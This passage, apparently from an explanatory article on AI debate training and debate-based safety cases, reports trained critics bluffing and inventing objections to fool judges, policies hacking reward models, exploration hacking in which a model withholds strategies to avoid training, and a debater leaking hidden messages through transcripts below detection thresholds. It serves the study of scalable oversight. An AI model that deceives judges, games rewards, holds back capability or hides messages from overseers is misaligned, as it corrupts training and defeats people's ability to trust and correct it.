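Even the limited critic was far from honest. Under its standard prompt, it was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. Prompting it instead to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. The trained critic either pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.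 In one published debate about a correct solution, the critic invented a contradiction in the proposer's treatment of a special case, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

Kenton and colleagues don't consider dishonest critiques a failure in themselves, as long as the objections count more against wrong solutions than against correct ones. Since they keep only the proposer's first answer, they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They admit that the critiques' capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws don't inspire confidence, and that a word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

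Choosing the limit is also difficult. Kenton's group could see accuracy collapse because they had the correct answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would still notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but would find it much harder to notice one that wins slightly too often, or a limit too tight for real objections to fit.

Restricting the proposer instead of adding a critic didn't help. The researchers had the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. They also had the judge compare two solutions and reward the one it preferred. The policy hacked this judge even faster than one reading a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

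### When a rebuttal helps

In the main experiment, the judge could have solved many of the problems without help. To make it depend more on the debate, Kenton's group switched off its private reasoning and told it to write fewer than 50 words. They compared RLAIF with debates that ended after the critique and with debates in which the proposer could also reply.

The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with a rebuttal, for less time with only a critique, and for the least time without a critic. The proposer's accuracy was also highest with a rebuttal and lowest without a critic. With a rebuttal, it came close to the accuracy achieved with the ordinary judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's but declined at about the same rate, so the researchers suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. The arithmetic of group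 comparisons is consistent with this, because the proposer keeps improving slowly as long as the judge favors correct answers even slightly, and stops improving when the judge no longer favors them.

With the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Elasky's group had found much the same in debates without training. The rebuttal may be unnecessary when the judge can check the critique itself. A critic trained for many steps against a weak judge also gives the proposer more to refute than an untrained critic.

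The transcripts were less encouraging than the scores. The critic mostly bluffed when it faced the weakened judge, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Many of its valid objections were about copying errors. The proposer used capital letters and made accusations of its own in its rebuttals. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides than when it saw only the critic's bluff.

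### Telling the models to lie

Kenton's group also prompted the proposer to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Accuracy started much lower but rose during training to a similar peak, both with debate and without a critic. At first the proposer followed the prompt, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The researchers suggest that solving them correctly was the easier way to win.

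Without a critic, the policy then hacked the judge, as before. With the weakened judge, it did this more slowly than a policy without the misleading prompt, apparently because it spent the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions.

In a further run with the weakened judge, the critic too was instructed to cause the wrong verdict. It invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it, which lowered MCC. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level as in ordinary debate. Wells and colleagues also saw answers improve under a judge that the critic had learned to fool.

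An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge. Following this one also directly lowered the reward, because the judge rejected most wrong answers. A model that had learned during earlier training to cheat only when no critic was likely to notice would lose much less reward, so training would do less to change its behavior.

### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising early in the main experiment, so the researchers tested whether it could do better. They froze a set of solutions, trained only the critic, and this time used the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions to new problems as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to the right verdict.

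So the critic could learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge rarely changed its vote. This difficulty may help explain why debate did not match RLVR. It also shows why a critic might bluff, since in an ordinary debate it earns the same reward for a rejection whether it explained a real error or exploited a weakness in the judge.

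### Why did one judge hold up and the other fail?

The two studies report opposite trends in the judge's reliability, even though the proposer improved in both. Several differences could explain this:

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH, mostly within the policy's reach | Harder contest problems |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No comparable limit |
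| Critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Judge during training | Rejects more and more correct solutions | Stays reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues point to how easy the problems were for Qwen, which could already solve most MATH questions and judge most solutions to them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. When nearly all solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can raise its reward mainly by getting correct solutions rejected. On harder problems, it can also earn reward by finding real errors.

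The word limit probably matters at least as much. A 768-token critique can exceed 500 words, several times the DeepMind critic's limit. Without a limit, the DeepMind critic hacked its judge too. The experiments therefore give the same result: an unrestricted critic will fool a weak judge. The good MCC results come from a game that the researchers had adjusted to prevent this.

When the critic succeeded, accuracy kept rising in the Qwen experiment but collapsed in DeepMind's preliminary runs. The group comparison may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. If the critic wins most debates, there is still some difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If it wins almost all of them, the attempts in most groups all get the same reward, and the few that win may do so through style or luck rather than correctness. The Qwen runs also lasted only about 100 steps, so accuracy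 might have fallen with more training.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton's group trained the proposer but kept the critic frozen. The results were similar to or worse than those of RLAIF without a critic, and the group concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found with best-of-N that a prompted critic was enough on most questions and that optimising it did not measurably improve accuracy.

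Best-of-N only selects among solutions from an unchanged model, whereas in reinforcement learning the proposer can learn which errors the critic overlooks and then make them on every problem. A frozen critic can't adapt to this, and *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) likewise warns that a static critic can become poorly matched to a model that keeps improving. DeepMind's transcripts suggest another reason, since the untrained critic often conceded, and a judge that trusts a mistaken concession is worse off than one with no critic.

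One clear advantage of a frozen critic is that it can't learn to hack the judge. Wells and colleagues were particularly interested in comparing trained and frozen critics but had not done so, so their experiment doesn't show whether training the critic helped. The DeepMind evidence is also limited, because the paper gives no figures for the frozen critics. It gives good reason to doubt that a best-of-N result will carry over to a long training run, but it doesn't establish that every frozen critic fails.

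A developer might also train the critic for something other than winning. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* rewards a critique if it targets a real weakness, the model being criticised acts on it, and the revised text improves in that respect. The critic would then no longer gain from condemning good work, though it could still learn to exploit the model that judges whether these conditions are met.

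### What the training costs, and where else it might work

Debate training is slower than RLAIF because it uses a lower learning rate and gives part of each batch to the critic. Using one set of weights for both roles takes half the memory of separate weights, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. With small models, Wells and colleagues paid only about $2.50 for a step of 512 four-turn debates, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. They estimated that a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

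Both experiments measured only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. That answer may be right even if the critic finds a flaw in the reasoning, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to give the correct verdict. On a task where the reasoning counts, pointing out the flaw might be enough, which would favour debate. But Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective tasks. They propose to test such tasks using a stronger model in place of an answer key.

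In both experiments, a judge also read new arguments about each new solution, so neither tests an answer-only reward model trained on stored verdicts. The closest comparison is DeepMind's RLAIF baseline, in which a frozen model scored each solution without a critique, as an answer-only reward model would. The policy learned to exploit that model within a single run. A reward model trained on debate verdicts might take longer to exploit, because it would have learned from objections that critics had raised. But when the policy found new exploits, there would be no critic to point them out.

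*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, reports a failed attempt at debate training. They used reinforcement learning to train models in a prover–estimator game, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The tasks required reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. An October 2026 review of the field by Carro and colleagues cites no judged-debate training run later than DeepMind's and describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

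## What must hold for debate training to produce an honest model?

Debate training has improved answers to mathematics problems, all of which researchers could check. A developer who wants to use a debate-trained model for work she can't check needs a reason to expect honest answers there too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what she would have to show. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm where its developers plan to use it. Buhl's group, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one to find out which evidence is missing. By honesty they mean giving correct answers.

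In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, and the main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. One copy of the model works in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | A proof that good play is feasible, training curves, and evidence that the model isn't holding back |
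| A model that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of the human judges |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training on new debates |
| The setting tolerates that many errors | An analysis of how the model could cause harm |

Buhl and her co-authors conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general because they mostly justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

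### Training that continues after deployment

A model that was honest in training may become less honest when its work changes, or may have been honest only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore have the developer keep training the model while it works. Debates assess every answer the model gives and every action it takes in the datacentre, and the developer updates the model on the verdicts every k steps. The developer also trains a version of the model to check the finished paper. This version debates the paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

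This plan uses verdicts on actions as rewards and verdicts on the paper to decide whether to accept it. A developer can therefore train on debates and also use them as a check.

Suppose a false paper has a 30% chance of passing a debate and a true paper has a 90% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing all of five debates is 0.2% for the false paper and 59% for the true one. But if the judge makes a systematic error that favors the false paper, that paper may pass all five.

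The fourth claim also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the model takes 200 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, about one run in 25,000 has ten or more. But the same error rate could also mean ten bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others. Buhl's group assume the worst about each remaining error, and they reset the datacentre so that a model can't spread one act of sabotage over several runs.

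Continued training can't help when a single action could cause a catastrophe, because the update comes too late. For such settings, Buhl and her co-authors suggest debating many candidate actions before the model takes any of them, which again uses debate as a check.

An answer-only reward model could score every action with little compute. But it would have been trained on verdicts about the old work, so when the work changed, the developer would need new debates just when she was counting on continued training to keep the model honest.

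### Has self-play reached an equilibrium?

The first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Training improves a policy only through small changes, so it may stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help but switching to a very different policy would.

Kovařík and Carey note that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give each player the same expected payoff. Training therefore can't settle at an equilibrium that gives a debater a lower expected payoff than another equilibrium would, but it can get stuck at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

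Buhl's group divide the claim into three parts. A proof could show the first, that there is an equilibrium that models with realistic computing power can play. Training curves that level off, as both debaters' did in the DeepMind experiment, could show the second, that training has reached a local equilibrium. Hardly any evidence supports the third, that the local equilibrium is also a global one. Algorithms can quickly solve similar games when all the strategies fit in a table, but nobody can list the strategies of a language model. A model may also have learned from many examples something that only an enormous argument could justify, which would make good play slow to learn.

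Levelling off is weak evidence of honest play, too. The DeepMind critic was still bluffing when its reward stopped rising.

A developer who uses debate only to check answers needs a critic that is good at attacking the answer being checked, and she can give it extra computing time for an important question. She doesn't need to show that training has converged. Training with an answer-only reward model involves no opponent, so there is no equilibrium between opponents to reach. If training converges, it converges on the answers the reward model scores highest, including any it scores highly by mistake.

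### Objections the critic never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model does. Suppose a critic knows an objection that would win, but raises it only once in a million debates because it has reasons to hide the objection from people. In a training run of 100,000 debates, the objection has only about a 10% chance of appearing. If it never appears, the critic's reward levels off just as it would if the critic had nothing more to learn. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

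Buhl and her co-authors call the lack of a defence "a major gap". They suggest several ways to look for it:

- Sample many outputs from a trusted model and see how much reward the best ones earn. This gives a lower bound on what further exploration should find.
- Freeze the proposer and continue training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the models were not holding back.
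- Deliberately build models that hold back, and test whether a proposed remedy works on them.

The second test fails if the critic keeps holding back, a serious possibility when both roles share weights. The researchers expect that solving this will require new methods for examining a model's internals.

They are nevertheless more optimistic about this problem than about detecting hidden goals directly, because a developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up much reward. She doesn't have to define scheming or identify the model's goals. But this is reassuring only if the reward is reliable, since a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's weaknesses. With an answer-only reward model, better exploration could make the answers worse.

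Holding back also undermines debate as a check, because a bad answer can be accepted if the critic withholds a single objection. The developer can reduce this risk by using a critic from a different model family, which is less likely to cooperate with the proposer. In training, she can reduce it by giving up self-play, but she then has to keep the two sides evenly matched.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

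The second claim, that good play leads to correct answers, can fail even if both debaters do their best. In the debate about how many primes are below 64, Bob wins because he can tell which of Alice's counts is false. But sometimes both debaters know an argument is wrong and neither can find the error.

For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime. Some quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce the factors, 7 and 13. For a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, a computer can run such a test almost instantly, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time.

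To defend her false claim, Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue for about 300 rounds until one possible factor is left. The judge divides by it and almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, so Alice wins, although both debaters knew from the start that she was wrong.

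If the judge instead ruled against Alice whenever Bob insisted that there was an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument, including a correct one. In this example, Bob could show the judge the result of the quick test. The problem is worse when he knows from experience that a conclusion is false but can't turn that experience into a short proof.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In experiments with human debaters, they had improved the rules to fix several other problems. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this. Five years later, Buhl's group still listed as an open question whether such arguments appear in practice as predicted.

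A reviewer who relies on such a debate accepts a wrong answer. If the verdict is a reward, Alice also learns to make more arguments of this kind. An answer-only reward model doesn't read the argument, so the argument can't affect its scores directly. But the model is trained on verdicts the argument has corrupted, and it has to score the claim without seeing any argument.

### Writing out every step

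One solution is to forbid Alice from making claims about whole ranges that she hasn't checked. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires her to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check every step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the debaters need only a realistic amount of computing and the judge needs much less. Alice could not defend her claim about the 600-digit number under these rules, because she would never finish writing out the divisions. The quick test, which is short enough to write out, would show that she is wrong.

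The researchers give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan says to leave out studies with clear flaws, which requires human judgement. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step.
2. Where a step needs human judgement, she estimates how many people would say yes. For one study, she says that three-quarters would find a clear flaw.
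3. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Since this is no more than 0.75, they record a "yes" and continue. Neither side can control the result.
4. Bob checks each step and stops the debate if he finds a wrong one.
5. The judge asks people about that step only. If their answers are close enough to Alice's estimate, she wins. Otherwise Bob wins.
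6. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts Alice's result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side has a winning strategy it can carry out efficiently, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human answers vary, the judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

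The theorem requires that small changes in human judgement not change the result too much. A plan is "K-Lipschitz" if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ always changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 people all to say yes, and each is certain to do so. If each probability falls to 99%, the conclusion is reached only 37% of the time. A drop of one percentage point for each person lowers the probability of the conclusion by 63 points, so K must be at least 63.

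The number of human judgements depends on K and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. With K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's estimate. The researchers chose these constants to make the proof work, not as a practical recommendation.

The more serious limitation is the need for a complete written argument. For a large software change, Alice would have to document why every piece of code works, including the parts Bob doesn't dispute. Some conclusions may have no argument of practical length that a human could check.

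The 2023 paper also describes debate both as a training signal and as a check on answers. During training, people answer the judge's questions. After training, the debate still runs but without human feedback, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. An answer-only reward model can't replace this check, because its input includes neither the steps nor Bob's choice of which step to dispute.

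Two debaters are necessary here because some theorems about checking a single prover more powerful than the checker fail when the computation includes human judgements that have no mathematical definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover proofs to some such computations. Where that works, a developer wouldn't need a second debater.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

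*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a game meant to let Alice make claims about whole ranges again without hiding an error in them. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is and doesn't have to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no to the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
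2. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
3. She says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The rules calculate what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains by the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses by it.
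6. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 to 5 on it.
7. At the last subclaim, a human judge gives the answer, and Alice wins or loses by the difference between it and Bob's probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and each round counts for more than the one before.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob uses the quick test and gives Alice's claim that the number is prime a probability of 0. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor (the smaller of two, say), but he has no idea which range it is. He therefore gives each of her ten claims a probability of 90%, while the probability that all ten are true is still 0. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing.

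Suppose the judge could now settle any one range. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. If she had admitted that the number wasn't prime, she would have received the reward in step 2.

An honest Alice who knows which subclaims are true can profit from any error Bob makes. But a dishonest Bob can hide a large error by spreading it over many subclaims. Suppose Alice makes a correct argument that needs all ten of its parts. Bob says that one part is false but he doesn't know which, so he gives each part a 90% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his claim, and each is off by only 0.1, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. If he does this at five levels, his error on the last claim is only 0.00001.

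The researchers therefore assume that Alice's argument is stable. Let ε be the highest probability that any one subclaim is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most

ρε

however the errors are arranged. Suppose a conclusion needs most of 12 studies to support a drug, and eight do. Removing any two of the eight destroys the majority. If Bob removes two at random, each of the eight has only a 1/4 chance of being removed, but the conclusion always fails. No arrangement does more damage with smaller chances, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all of 12 claims, one error is enough, so ρ = 12. Scientific evidence is often stable in this sense, while long mathematical proofs are not.

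If Alice has a ρ-stable argument with d levels and can answer all of its subclaims correctly, the theorem guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so unstable arguments don't let Alice win with wrong answers. They do make the method less useful, because she can lose with a correct argument.

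Training also takes fewer debates when ρ is smaller. With five levels and ten subclaims at each, a critic who chose subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of 1,000 debates.

### What the theorems leave to experiments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough Bob exists, but their method of constructing him can't be run because it repeatedly compares his probabilities with the truth, which would take an exponential amount of computing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find him. The computing power he needs grows by a factor of 2³ᑫ when Alice splits a claim into q subclaims at a time, or about a billion for ten subclaims, so she has to break each claim into very few parts.

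An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects. A correct theorem still doesn't ensure successful training. Guan and Hou tried to train models on a game of this kind and failed.

The equilibrium in the theorem is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds the best response. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from a critic who has adapted to her. An answer-only reward model reverses this order, because the developer fixes the reward model first and Alice then looks for the best response to it.

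The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. That is enough for training, because occasional wrong rewards can cancel out, but a reviewer who relies on a single verdict may get a wrong one. The doubly-efficient protocol suits that reviewer better because its probabilities hold for every question it covers.

Even perfect play could lead to false answers. Debate approximates an ideal process that examines every possible argument and asks people about every final claim, and Buhl's group doubt that this process would always find the truth. For example, a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth trying may be impossible to justify step by step. Alice could also use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each is true but the conclusion is false. Questioning separate copies of a debater can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step.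 The theorems also don't correct for a judge's systematic errors. These errors would affect her verdicts whether they were used as rewards or as a single check, and an answer-only reward model would learn the same errors from its labels.

### A correct verdict can leave room for another aim

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an honest debater can win with many different selections of true evidence. For example, a debater correctly arguing that a bridge is unsafe can choose facts that suggest neglect if it also wants people to blame the maintenance crew. A reward for winning doesn't discourage this, because the verdict is still correct.

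Holland and colleagues analyzed mathematically how a debater, Alice, could leak a hidden yes-or-no message through the transcript of the doubly-efficient protocol. At every step, she adds a small amount Δ to her honest probability if the message is "yes" and subtracts Δ if it is "no". If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, Bob almost never has grounds to stop the debate. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation outputs yes. The information in the transcript about her message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the transcript reveals most of the message.

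These are theorems, and the researchers ran no experiments. With K = 1, the largest bias safe for Alice is 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million steps. This trick is therefore no threat to today's short debates. Choosing which true facts to mention gives a debater far more freedom than shifting a probability, but the theorems don't measure that.

As a partial remedy, Holland and his co-authors let Bob also object when Alice's estimates have leaned the same way over the last W steps. The judge can then catch biases of 1/(d√W) or more. Once W exceeds 256, this includes biases that would otherwise go undetected. A longer window catches smaller biases but gives the judge more work. The extra check stops only a steady bias in the numbers, not a misleading choice of evidence.

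This problem matters most to a developer who uses debate as a check, because people read the transcripts and may act on more than the verdict. If she trains on debates but deploys only the proposer's answer, users don't see the arguments. But training hasn't removed the other aim, and the proposer can still pursue it by choosing among correct answers. A reward model that scores only answers also misses this, because it gives equally correct answers similar scores unless someone has trained it to detect what else they convey.
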